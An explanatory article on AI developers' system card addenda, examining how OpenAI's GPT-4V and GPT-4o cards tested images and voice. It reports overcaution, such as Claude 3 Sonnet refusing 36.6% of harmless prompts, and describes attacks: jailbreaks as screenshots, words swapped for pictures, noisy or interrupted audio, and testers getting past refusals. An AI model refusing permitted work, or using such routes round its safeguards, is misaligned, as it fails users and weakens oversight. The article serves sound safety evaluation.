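# System card addenda for new modalities and features on released AI models

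## What a system card addendum is

A system card is a public report in which an AI developer describes a model's risks, the safety tests that informed its release, and its safeguards. It covers the model as people will use it, with filters and usage rules in place. A system card addendum is a shorter document that extends an existing card to cover a feature, variant, later version or new modality that the card left out. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, speech or video. The released model that the addition builds on is the parent model.

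GPT-4o is a typical example of a model with an addendum. It already had a system card when OpenAI gave it the ability to generate images in March 2025, and the company published an addendum rather than a second full card. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers what OpenAI called the "marginal risks" of the feature, meaning the risks that image generation adds to those of a model already in use. For everything else, readers have to go back to the original card and decide how much of it still applies.

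### From model cards to system cards

The model card is the older form. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by people at Google, proposed it and was presented at a conference in January 2019. Hospitals, employers and police forces were using trained models with very little documentation, and people often discovered the faults only after release. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The paper proposed a record of one or two pages under nine headings, including the intended uses, the test results for different groups of people, and caveats. It includes two examples, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Its template also has a line for the model's version and how that version differs from earlier ones, which an addendum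 roughly expands into a separate document.

A card about a model explains only part of a product that uses it. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), published with a pilot card for the ranking of Instagram's feed, gives the example of an image classifier that might flag harmful posts in one system and help to recommend posts in another. A description of the classifier alone would tell a reader little about either system. The accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), proposes that a system card should describe the components, how they interact and how the system uses people's data. Meta also noted that its systems change all the time, so a card goes out of date, and it considered adding time stamps.

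OpenAI applied the name to generative models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, and a footnote there cites both model cards and system cards as inspiration. The card covers usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. But OpenAI left GPT-4's image capabilities out of the card's scope, even though the same report shows GPT-4 reading charts and explaining a photograph of a man ironing on the roof of a taxi. Six months later, the company made image input available to users and published the *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023). Although it was titled as a full card, it was close to an addendum in function, since OpenAI built on the safety work for GPT-4 and went deeper only into images.

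A document's title is still a poor guide to its contents. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper about system cards, notes that Google favours model cards for its Gemini and Gemma models and puts system-level safety material in other documents. OpenAI uses several labels. In late November 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent updates. Three were addenda, covering GPT-Rosalind-6, a dated update of GPT-6 Luna, and GPT-6.1 Terra. The Terra addendum extends the card of GPT-6 Astra, although Terra has its own name and number. Three more were system cards, including one for the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.6. The other two were an "update" on a pair of models and a model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse material.

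Image generation got an addendum in 2025 and its own system card a year later. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the feature's safety stack, the layers that block harmful requests or outputs, has the same foundations as the stack of version 1.5. Addenda can also cover changes other than new modalities. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) concerns a change in how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers the next iteration of the same chat models.

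Anthropic has also published addenda for its Claude models. It added two to the *Claude 3 Model Card* in 2024, the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* in June and a further *Model Card Addendum* in October. In August 2025 it issued a *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, an improved version of Claude Opus 4.

### Two kinds of test

Cards and addenda report tests for harmful content and tests for catastrophic risk, and the two work differently.

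The *GPT-4 Technical Report* defines harmful content as content that breaks OpenAI's policies or may harm individuals, groups or society, such as hate speech and encouragement to self-harm. To test for it, a developer collects and runs prompts that try to elicit such content, has people or an automatic classifier judge the results, and summarizes the judgments as a rate. The developer wants to know how the system behaves with its safeguards on, both in ordinary use and under attack.

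Tests for catastrophic risk assess whether a model could help someone who intends serious harm, such as by helping a person without training make a biological weapon or by carrying out a large part of a major cyberattack. The results are used to judge whether the model reaches a set threshold. OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, in which "High capability" is the level at which a model must have specified safeguards before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and finds that none reaches High in AI self-improvement.

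Refusals improve a model's results in a test for harmful content, but they hide what it can do in a capability test. If a model declines every question about pathogens, for example, testers don't learn what it could tell someone who got around the refusals. Anthropic had this problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its testers used internal techniques to get answers without refusals, so that they could estimate how a version trained only to be helpful would have performed. The company conceded that the estimate might still be too low, because the model could hedge its answers even when it didn't refuse.

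Test settings can differ as well. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its content tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, to reflect the great majority of use. It ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, to find an upper bound.

An addendum for a model that starts to produce images needs new content tests, because scores for written answers don't apply to images. An earlier assessment of catastrophic risk is easier to carry over, because it concerns the model's knowledge and skills, which adding a voice or an image generator seems at first not to change.

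### The two scores

OpenAI often reports two scores for content tests, as it did in the GPT-4o addendum. The not_unsafe score measures how often the system avoids forbidden output, and not_overrefuse measures how often it avoids blocking a permitted request. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose testers send an image generator 100 forbidden requests and 100 permitted ones. The generator produces four forbidden images, and its filters block ten permitted requests. Then not_unsafe is 96/100, or 0.96, and not_overrefuse is 90/100, or 0.90. When the developer makes the filters stricter, the generator produces two forbidden images, but the filters block 18 permitted requests.

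| Invented system | Forbidden images produced | Permitted requests blocked | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filters | 4 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Stricter filters | 2 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Blocks everything | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Blocks nothing | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

It is easy to get a perfect score on either measure alone, as the last two rows show. Some released models have also been too cautious. Anthropic found that Claude 3 Sonnet refused 36.6% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 1.7%.

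Anthropic reports the same information in a different format. For Claude Opus 4.1, it gave a harmless response rate of 98.76% on requests that broke its rules and a refusal rate of 0.08% on benign ones, which would be about 0.988 and 0.999 in OpenAI's terms. It would be a mistake to rank the two companies' systems by these figures, because a score depends on the prompts used. For example, 0.96 against skilled attackers is a better result than 0.96 on everyday requests.

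### Four ways to treat a claim in the parent's card

Take an invented text model, M, whose card contains the claim that M gives a novice no serious help towards a biological weapon. The developer now lets M listen and speak, and writes an addendum. It can treat the old claim in four ways. Here is an invented line for each:

- Test it afresh: "Novices followed M's spoken guidance through a harmless laboratory procedure and succeeded no more often than novices with a search engine."
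- Run a converted test, which is a test written for text and repeated through another modality: "We had the 300 biology questions from M's card read aloud, and M answered 41% correctly, against 42% in writing."
- Inherit it with a stated reason: "We did not repeat the biology tests, because a separate component produces the speech and the model that composes the answers is unchanged."
- Inherit it silently: "This addendum covers speech. For other topics, see the system card for M."

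As a result of the last two lines, M has an inherited claim, meaning a claim the developer took from an earlier card without a new test.

A new test is the most informative and usually the most expensive. Converting an existing written test costs much less and allows a clean comparison, since only the modality changes, but it misses anything the written questions didn't cover. For example, a voice can talk someone through a procedure while both their hands are busy, and reading a quiz aloud does not measure that.

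A stated reason for leaving out results at least gives outsiders something to check. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for biological research, omits results from other domains. It explains that OpenAI trained the model incrementally from GPT-5.5, that the two have comparable capabilities outside biology, and that both received the same safety training. Someone with access to both models could test the claim about capabilities. Other stated reasons have much less support. A test arranged by OpenAI had found that GPT-4 probably could not yet replicate itself. When the company connected an image generator to ChatGPT later that year, its testers did not concentrate on self-replication. A footnote in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the generator "does not meaningfully alter the risk landscape" in that area. This is plausible for an image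 generator, but it is a judgement unsupported by measurement.

Developers sometimes cite a policy to justify relying on an earlier model's safety results. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed comprehensive new tests for catastrophic risk only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo them. That meant either a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but ran automated tests anyway. Such a justification shows that the developer followed its policy. Whether the earlier conclusions still hold for the new model depends on how well the policy's conditions predict an increase in risk.

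An addendum is hardest to interpret when it omits whether the earlier verdict still applies. The developer may have thought the answer too obvious to print, or nobody there may have raised the question. A bare assurance that the verdict still applies is only slightly better, because it shows that someone considered the question but not why they were satisfied.

A developer can also treat different risks differently in one document, for example by running new tests on the content a feature produces but relying on an earlier finding about biological weapons. The earlier finding may still hold. Repeating every test for every feature would be slow and often pointless, and a developer that knows how the feature works may have good reason to expect the same result. But it is hard to distinguish these cases from ones in which the feature has changed something the old tests measured, or created a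 route to harm that they didn't cover.

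## Image input: the GPT-4V card of 2023

GPT-4V is OpenAI's name for GPT-4 with image input, and the training process was the same for both. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 on text and images in 2022. In March 2023, it released the model to the public for text only and gave a few outside users access to image input. The GPT-4V card of September 2023 therefore documented a new use of an existing model, and OpenAI could draw on half a year of trials when writing it.

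### The trials

OpenAI first tested the model with Be My Eyes, an organization that builds tools for blind and low-vision people. They worked together on Be My AI, which describes photographs a user takes with a phone. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it between March and early August 2023. By September the group had grown to 16,000, who asked for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers complained that the model made basic mistakes in a confident tone, and one caught it describing an item that wasn't on a menu. OpenAI made such errors less common during the pilot, but Be My Eyes still warned users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street.

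Many testers also wanted to know what people looked like, including their own families. OpenAI was wary of this because a model that describes faces might also identify strangers or make biased guesses about them. The company chose to work towards a version of Be My AI that could describe a face without naming the person.

In a second trial, more than 1,000 alpha testers used image input over three months, and OpenAI sampled their traffic from July and August. A fifth of the sampled prompts were general questions about an image, such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" Other prompts asked for diagnoses or advice on medication. OpenAI used the sample to refine its tests and safeguards.

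OpenAI also recruited outside red teamers, experts who probe a system for faults. In the card, it thanks 25 people by name and says that taking part did not mean endorsing the release. It had engaged more than 50 experts for the text model, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*.

The red teamers for GPT-4V concentrated on problems specific to images. Medically trained testers sometimes got both right and wrong answers to the same question about a scan, and OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical function. When testers showed the model two state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. It usually refused requests that named a well-known hate group, but it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising a group when the tester supplied a picture instead of the name.

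### The two converted tests

OpenAI converted two sets of existing text tests into tests with images to check whether users could get around GPT-4's text safeguards by moving part of a request into an image.

OpenAI collected known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training, and turned them into screenshots. The wording stays the same, but a filter that checks only typed text would miss it. Academic researchers had already reported that images could be used to jailbreak models.

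OpenAI also took GPT-4's test questions on self-harm and on violent or erotic material and replaced up to two words in each with pictures. A picture of a knife, for example, could stand for a violent verb. This is a harder test than a screenshot, because the text and the picture may each be harmless on their own, and the model has to combine them to see what the user wants.

OpenAI made training data in the same way. GPT-4 picked out the two most harmful short phrases in each text prompt, OpenAI replaced them with images from the web, and human reviewers removed the poor substitutions. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse the resulting prompts.

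The card gives these refusal rates for the version that OpenAI released:

| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Forbidden text prompts, shown as screenshots | 100% (the internal target) |
| Identifying a person in a photograph | More than 98% |
| Illicit advice | 97.2% |
| Guesses about a person that the image cannot support, such as who is more dangerous | 100% |

The 100% for screenshots is for the whole system, not the model alone. OpenAI ran uploaded images through software that extracts any text, then scored that text with its moderation tools, so it could check a screenshot much as it checked a typed prompt. Clear type on a plain background is about the easiest case for such software, so the result is weak evidence about images that convey a request without words. OpenAI measured the 97.2% for illicit advice after training the model on prompts with substituted pictures, and the rate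 could be lower for combinations of text and image unlike those in the training.

For the identification test, OpenAI used photographs of celebrities, members of Congress, and its own employees, who stood in for private individuals. It reported that it could reduce the model's accuracy at naming people to 0%.

These all measure caution, and none of the tests listed in the card checked how often the model refused a permitted request, which OpenAI later scored as not_overrefuse. A model that refused every question about a photograph of a person would therefore have scored perfectly on two of the four rows. OpenAI acknowledged that its refusals about people were "fairly broad but imperfect". It also scored the style of refusals, counting only short and concise ones as correct. By that standard, 72.2% of refusals of illicit advice were correct, up from 44.4%, as were 50% of refusals to make unsupported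 guesses, up from 7.5%.

OpenAI also relied on safeguards that it had built for GPT-4 and for its DALL·E image generators. It checked one of these in internal tests, where GPT-4V refused forbidden text requests as well as the text model did. OpenAI has since made tests of image input routine. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), for example, includes scores for forbidden requests that combine text with an image.

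### Footnote 2

OpenAI addressed catastrophic risk in a footnote to its list of red-teaming topics. The footnote says that GPT-4's card had covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, weapons development, "system interaction", and emergent properties such as self-replication. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4V "inherits the assessment in those areas", and that they were not a key focus because "image input does not meaningfully alter the capabilities" involved.

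OpenAI gave a reason for this inherited claim but no score to support that reason. It didn't report running any of the earlier tests with images, or comparing how the model answers a dangerous question with and without a picture.

The inherited assessment did not cover images either, since OpenAI had left them out of GPT-4's card. That card therefore did not address whether image input made GPT-4 more useful for building a weapon, yet OpenAI answered this question in the GPT-4V card by referring back to it. The evidence in the GPT-4 card was also preliminary. Much of it came from expert red teaming, which OpenAI described there as "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

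Two other passages in the GPT-4V card seem to conflict with the footnote. One concerns CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. OpenAI tested the model on them and warned that the ability to solve them lets AI systems interact with systems intended for humans. That looks like a change in system interaction, one of the areas where the footnote rules out a meaningful change.

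Red teamers who tested GPT-4V's scientific proficiency found that it could extract complex information from images, including specialized figures from scientific publications and detailed diagrams. In some instances it understood advanced science from recent papers and could criticize claims of new discoveries. It also made basic mistakes, such as merging nearby labels, missing mathematical symbols, and failing to follow colours and positions in a figure. It sometimes stated false things with authority, and it was unreliable at identifying dangerous materials from pictures. OpenAI described this as "imperfect but increased proficiency" and said the model might therefore appear useful for certain dangerous tasks, although its errors limited that use.

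The footnote and this section can both be right if the increase was too small to count as meaningful, which is quite plausible for the GPT-4V of 2023. But they give different reasons for reassurance. According to the footnote, images make no real difference to what the model can do in these areas, whereas this section says that images do help, but not much, because the model isn't yet good enough at reading them. There is some evidence for the second reason, since testers tried the model and recorded its mistakes. But that reason will no longer apply once a model reads technical images reliably, so a developer that relied on it would have to test each new model.

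### The virology troubleshooting test

Checking the footnote properly would require biology questions that depend on pictures. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risk, has since produced a set called the Virology Capabilities Test. It measures practical knowledge of virology, mainly the ability to work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. The test covers methods that could be misused, but SecureBio says it leaves out overtly hazardous material.

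OpenAI uses a version with 350 questions in its own assessments, all written and reviewed by virologists with PhDs. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects all the true statements and none of the false ones. Guessing rarely earns credit, because four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024.

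Experts also do badly. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this to 31% and treats a score above it as one of several signs of High capability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that experts taking tests in this format had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

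Recent models score far above the experts. In April 2026 SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on a version with 322 questions, and it beat every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have reached similar scores on the questions without images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has results for 13 of them, including the company's own, Beam.

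| Model | Questions | Score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Full test, 322 questions | 52.0% | All scored lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Virology test | About 54% | All scored lower |
| GLM-5.2 | 107 text-only questions | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Beam | 107 text-only questions | 52% | 21.1% |

The table does not show that images make no difference, because both the models and the questions differ. The 107 text-only questions come from a July 2026 version of the test with 279 questions, of which the other 172 (62%) need images. Reflection AI warns that its results do not represent performance on the complete test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) raises the same difficulty, because its model was roughly level with the experts but was tested on just 101 text-only questions.

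Scores also depend on the test's format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared how three developers reported the test. OpenAI at first used an easier format with a single correct answer, in which its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. When SecureBio ran the two models in the format it recommends, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. This improvement did not show in the easier format, and a reader who compared 59% from one card with 44% from another would have wrongly concluded that performance had declined.

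SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 comes closest to measuring the role of the images. It charts one model's results on the full test and on the text-only questions separately, and the two scores together give the model's score on the image questions. If a model scores 52% on all 279 questions of the July version and 58% on the 107 without images, it must have scored about 48% on the 172 with images. This ten-point gap could mean that the model reads images poorly or that those questions are harder for other reasons. Expert scores on the same two groups would help distinguish between these explanations.

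In a better experiment, testers would give a model the same questions with their images, without them, and with a virologist's written descriptions in their place. Comparing the first two conditions would show whether the model gets anything from the images. The third would show whether an image helps more than a good description, which matters because a novice may not know what to describe. None of the results above comes from such a comparison, so the test shows that models now outscore experts on questions that include images, but not how much image input contributes.

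Other evidence on how well models read scientific images is mixed. One of SecureBio's experts gave GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study, and the model correctly interpreted them and judged their significance. This was only a single informal trial, but the result is a clear advance on the muddled labels of 2023. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of life science images, includes a question about which panels of a tissue slide show clearly defined blood vessels. Two panels do, and every model found the one with stained vessels, but almost none reported the other.

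OpenAI has since treated the lack of image input as a limit on biological risk. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that handle only text. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that a text-only design "inherently limits applicability in visually-dependent laboratory contexts". If so, adding image input should make a model more useful in a laboratory, at least once it interprets images well. OpenAI could consistently hold that GPT-4V interpreted images too poorly in 2023 for this to matter. But it supported neither the claim about gpt-oss nor the reason in footnote 2 with a measurement of what image input adds.

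## Voice: the GPT-4o card of 2024

In 2024, OpenAI faced the question of whether speech made GPT-4o more dangerous, which it had not measured for images. Speech was harder to assess by analogy with text than it would have been a year earlier.

ChatGPT had been able to talk since September 2023, using a chain of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), GPT-4 could not observe tone, background noise or multiple speakers this way, and replies took 5.4 seconds on average. The chain did make safety testing easier, because the model that wrote the answers handled only text and its results on text tests applied directly. GPT-4o responds in about a third of a second and uses a single neural network to take in and produce sound, so OpenAI could no longer assume that a model trained to refuse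 a written request would also refuse a spoken one.

### A release in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and began releasing it that day, but only with text and image input and text output. The company wrote that audio presented "a variety of novel risks" and promised a system card. The announcement already included a risk scorecard, dated May 8, that rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

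OpenAI planned to give a small group of paying users the new voice mode in late June but postponed this by a month, partly to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content, as 9to5Google (2024) reported. The trial started on July 30, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice features launching today*. OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the feature's safety tests, nine days later, on August 8.

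In late September OpenAI extended voice to all Plus and Team subscribers outside the European Union and five other European countries, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list the web version in November, and live video and screen sharing in December. Nearly all voice users have since moved to a newer model, GPT-Live, and OpenAI plans to retire this voice mode on December 11, 2026, except for live video and screen sharing.

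The card came three months late for text and images, but before most people had access to voice. OpenAI focused on speech and covered the content risks of text and images mainly in a footnote, where it reported finding no risks beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards.

### Four phases of red teaming

More than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, and OpenAI released the text version before they finished. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. OpenAI divided the testing into four phases, each with a later version of the model.

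| Phase | Red teamers | Inputs | Outputs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and multiple exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multiple exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Multiple exchanges in real time |

Testers used an internal tool in phases 1 to 3. In phase 4 they talked to the model through the iPhone app, which was much closer to how customers would use it. Some of the features testers tried were released much later, with video input arriving in December 2024 and image output in March 2025.

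The red teamers looked for forbidden content, misinformation, impersonation, privacy problems and signs of emotional attachment, among other things. They also explored the model's abilities in natural science. OpenAI used their findings to design quantitative tests and reused some of their recordings to check its safeguards. For example, recordings in several languages showed that a classifier for detecting the wrong voice performed unevenly across them.

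### Turning written tests into spoken ones

OpenAI already had large sets of written test questions, and it converted many of them to speech:

1. Testers took a prompt from an existing text test.
2. A speech generator, such as OpenAI's Voice Engine, read the prompt aloud.
3. GPT-4o received the recording and answered in speech.
4. A classifier built for text scored a transcript of the answer.

These are converted tests, like the screenshots of jailbreaks in the GPT-4V card.

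OpenAI described several limits of the method. Some text is hard to read aloud, including code, text that depends on spacing, and algebra full of symbols. For example, the speech generator garbled an algebra question with symbols such as "p(x) -> xp(x)", but worked well on a question about how much light a telescope gathers. OpenAI left out or rewrote text that was hard to read aloud because it thought users were unlikely to speak it. When the model gave a wrong answer, the speech generator could also have caused the error.

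Synthetic speech also differs from the speech of real users. OpenAI noted that intonation, emotional tone, background noise and cross-talk might change the model's behaviour in ways the tests might not capture. It tested accents with 27 recorded voices from speakers in a wide range of countries. The model's safety behaviour did not vary across the voices, and its scores on four general tests were only marginally lower than with OpenAI's preset voices. All 27 speakers used English, however.

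The last limit is that a transcript of the model's replies leaves out sound effects, background noise and any change of voice. This mattered in practice, since OpenAI was still warning in its June 2025 release notes of rare unintended sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music.

### Two sets of scores

OpenAI reported that refusals transferred strongly from text to audio. In the web version of the card, GPT-4o scored slightly higher in audio than in text both on avoiding forbidden content (not_unsafe, 1.0 versus 0.99) and on not refusing permitted requests (not_overrefuse, 0.91 versus 0.89).

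The card's PDF gives the figures above in an appendix but lower scores in the main text.

| Where the scores appear | not_unsafe, text | not_unsafe, audio | not_overrefuse, text | not_overrefuse, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web version, and appendix of the PDF | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Main text of the PDF | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The copy that OpenAI posted to a preprint archive in October 2024 still had the lower scores. The company did not explain the difference. The lower scores may come from an earlier model or a different set of prompts. The two versions of the card also differ in other places, such as the number of tasks the evaluation organization METR gave the model (77 or 86).

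Text and audio scores differ by at most two points in either set, so both sets support the broad claim that refusals transferred. But for forbidden content, the sets differ on whether the model did worse in speech or in text. In the set with lower scores, it gave unsafe answers to about seven in 100 spoken prompts and five in 100 written ones. In the set with higher scores, it gave them to one in 100 written prompts and almost no spoken ones. OpenAI did not give the number of prompts, so it is impossible to judge whether a gap of this size is more than chance.

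The appendix also gives scores for the more serious kinds of content. For sexual content involving minors, not_unsafe was 0.98 in both text and audio. For advice on non-violent crime, it was 0.97 in text and 1.0 in audio.

### Noise and interruptions

Among the card's other known limitations, OpenAI reported "anecdotal evidence" that the model's safety behaviour became less robust when the input audio was of poor quality or contained background noise or echoes. It saw a similar effect when users interrupted the model, intentionally or not, while it was speaking. OpenAI listed these among problems whose remedies were "nascent or still in development".

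This is compatible with a score of 1.0 because the converted tests used clean recordings, which are favourable conditions. People talk to their phones in cars and kitchens, and someone trying to get forbidden content can add noise or interrupt on purpose. OpenAI gave no failure rate for either case, only a warning. Outside researchers later studied audio attacks in more detail.

As a second layer of protection, OpenAI transcribed both sides of the conversation, ran its existing moderation model on the transcripts, and blocked the output for certain severe categories. It also blocked replies to spoken requests for erotic or violent content, since it may be more evocative when spoken. Like the tests, these filters have the weakness of examining only words. OpenAI noted that it had not designed its restrictions on erotic and violent speech to cover moans, screams or gunshots, although there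 was some evidence that the model refused to produce sound effects. For music, it built separate filters that worked on the audio, and it told the model not to sing during the first trial.

### Imitated voices and identified speakers

Some of the risks had no written equivalent that OpenAI could convert to speech. For example, GPT-4o occasionally began to speak in the user's voice. In one recording, the model bursts out "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's. OpenAI linked some of these incidents to very short, often inaudible user messages, caused by a cough or a noisy place such as a car.

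A model that can copy a voice could help people commit fraud, so OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use only preset voices made with actors. It also built a classifier that compares the output with the chosen voice as the model speaks. If the voices don't match, the system ends the conversation.

The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests (a recall of 1.0). Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in a sample of about 20 other widely spoken languages.

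A much larger share of the classifier's flags could be false alarms in ordinary use, because the measured precision depends on how common deviations were in the test. If half of OpenAI's test clips contained a deviation, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal clips. If only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation, the same classifier would catch it but also cut off about 42 normal conversations. These proportions are hypothetical because OpenAI did not publish the real ones. It acknowledged that the system disconnected more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. Recall matters more for safety, and the main uncertainty about it is whether the test clips resembled the deviations that would occur in real use.

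Speaker identification resembles a problem OpenAI already knew from photographs. It trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, but to still name the source of famous quotations. The model may attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln no matter who says it, but it should refuse to name a celebrity who says something ordinary.

| Test | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
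|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker when it should | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answers when it should | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Responds correctly to questions about a speaker's traits | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The second row improves on the GPT-4V card, in which OpenAI had measured only refusals to identify people. It shows that the released model still mishandled about one in six permitted requests. In the last row, the model should refuse to guess things that a voice cannot reveal, such as intelligence, but may give a hedged answer about an accent.

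OpenAI also suspected that a humanlike voice would encourage people to treat the model as a person. During early testing, users said things like "This is our last day together." These cases seemed harmless to OpenAI, and it said it would study emotional reliance further, but it reported no measurements.

### The verdict on catastrophic risk

OpenAI wrote that its findings on catastrophic risk indicated that voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". At the time, the Preparedness Framework had four risk categories, each rated on four levels from low to critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards. GPT-4o received the same ratings as in May.

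The tests behind those ratings were almost entirely in text:

| Risk | What the testers did | Modality | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Gave the model 172 hacking challenges | Text | Low |
| Biological threats | Had experts and novices answer questions with the internet or with GPT-4o, and ran automated tests | Text | Low |
| Autonomy | Asked the model to set up servers and other software, among other tasks | Text | Low |
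| Persuasion | Measured changes in political opinion | Text | Medium, marginally |
| Persuasion | Measured changes in party preference | Voice | Low |

After the text-only release, two independent organizations, METR and Apollo Research, also tested GPT-4o for autonomy and for the ability to deceive its overseers. OpenAI grouped their work with the tests that focused on text and vision. Its findings about voice therefore come from a test in one of four categories, which is still more than it reported for GPT-4V.

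### The persuasion study

OpenAI recruited more than 3,800 people for the voice study, all in US states where three election forecasters considered the Senate race safe. Participants either listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, with GPT-4o in some groups and a human in others. OpenAI measured how much participants' hypothetical party preferences shifted, and asked again a week later. It had registered the thresholds for each risk level in advance.

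| What participants heard | Immediate effect | Effect after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a human | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Clip voiced by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Clip voiced by a human | 7.82% | 1.19% |

The AI clips had 78% of the immediate effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones. Little of any effect remained after a week. After the follow-up survey, OpenAI played participants clips that argued for the opposite side, to limit any lasting influence.

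This is good evidence that GPT-4o's voice was no more persuasive than a human's in a single encounter. It is weaker evidence about how much voice added to GPT-4o's persuasiveness, because the study had no group that read the same arguments from the model. OpenAI had tested text separately, comparing the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI versions were not more persuasive overall, but they were in three of 12 comparisons, which was enough for a marginal medium rating. That study measured opinions on political topics, whereas the voice study measured party preference. The medium rating for text and low rating for voice therefore do not show that people find GPT-4o less convincing when it speaks.

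The comparison with humans also leaves out scale. A campaign needs a person for every human conversation but could run thousands of AI conversations at once, so 65% of the human effect might be plenty. The effects were small after a week, which makes this less worrying, at least for a single exposure.

### The untested categories

The lack of voice tests for cybersecurity and autonomy is easy to defend, because the tasks consist of writing code and typing commands, and it is hard to see how speaking would help. A more general argument, which OpenAI did not spell out, is that anyone who wanted dangerous information from GPT-4o could already get it in writing, so the text results set an upper limit for voice if the model knows no more when it speaks.

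The argument is weaker for biological threats, because a voice model can guide someone in a laboratory while their hands are busy. Live video later also let users show the model what they were doing. OpenAI's test used text and only had people answer questions, so it could not measure either advantage.

Converting a text test to speech would have been an easy start. OpenAI had already used spoken questions on virology and computer security in its check on accents, though to compare GPT-4o's results across voices, not between speech and text. Elsewhere in the card, it was more cautious about assuming that text results carry over to speech. After reporting 22 text tests of medical knowledge, it wrote that future work should examine whether the transfer seen for refusals extended to those results. The same uncertainty applies to knowledge of biological threats, although poorer performance in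 speech would make the model safer in that area.

The verdict was probably right for GPT-4o. OpenAI rated the model low in these three categories before counting any safeguards, because it lacked the capability for a higher rating. For example, it solved none of the university-level hacking challenges and completed none of the full self-replication tasks in 100 trials. Noise and interruptions weakened the model's refusals, but this had little bearing on the verdict. It would matter much more for a model with High capability.

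## Image generation: the GPT-4o addendum of March 2025

OpenAI showed examples of GPT-4o's image output when it announced the model in May 2024, but users waited more than ten months to try it, as Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. The feature reached ChatGPT on March 25, 2025, and OpenAI published the addendum to GPT-4o's card the same day. Most of the addendum's 11 pages concern forbidden content, and catastrophic risk gets one footnote, as it did in the GPT-4V card.

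### Three new abilities

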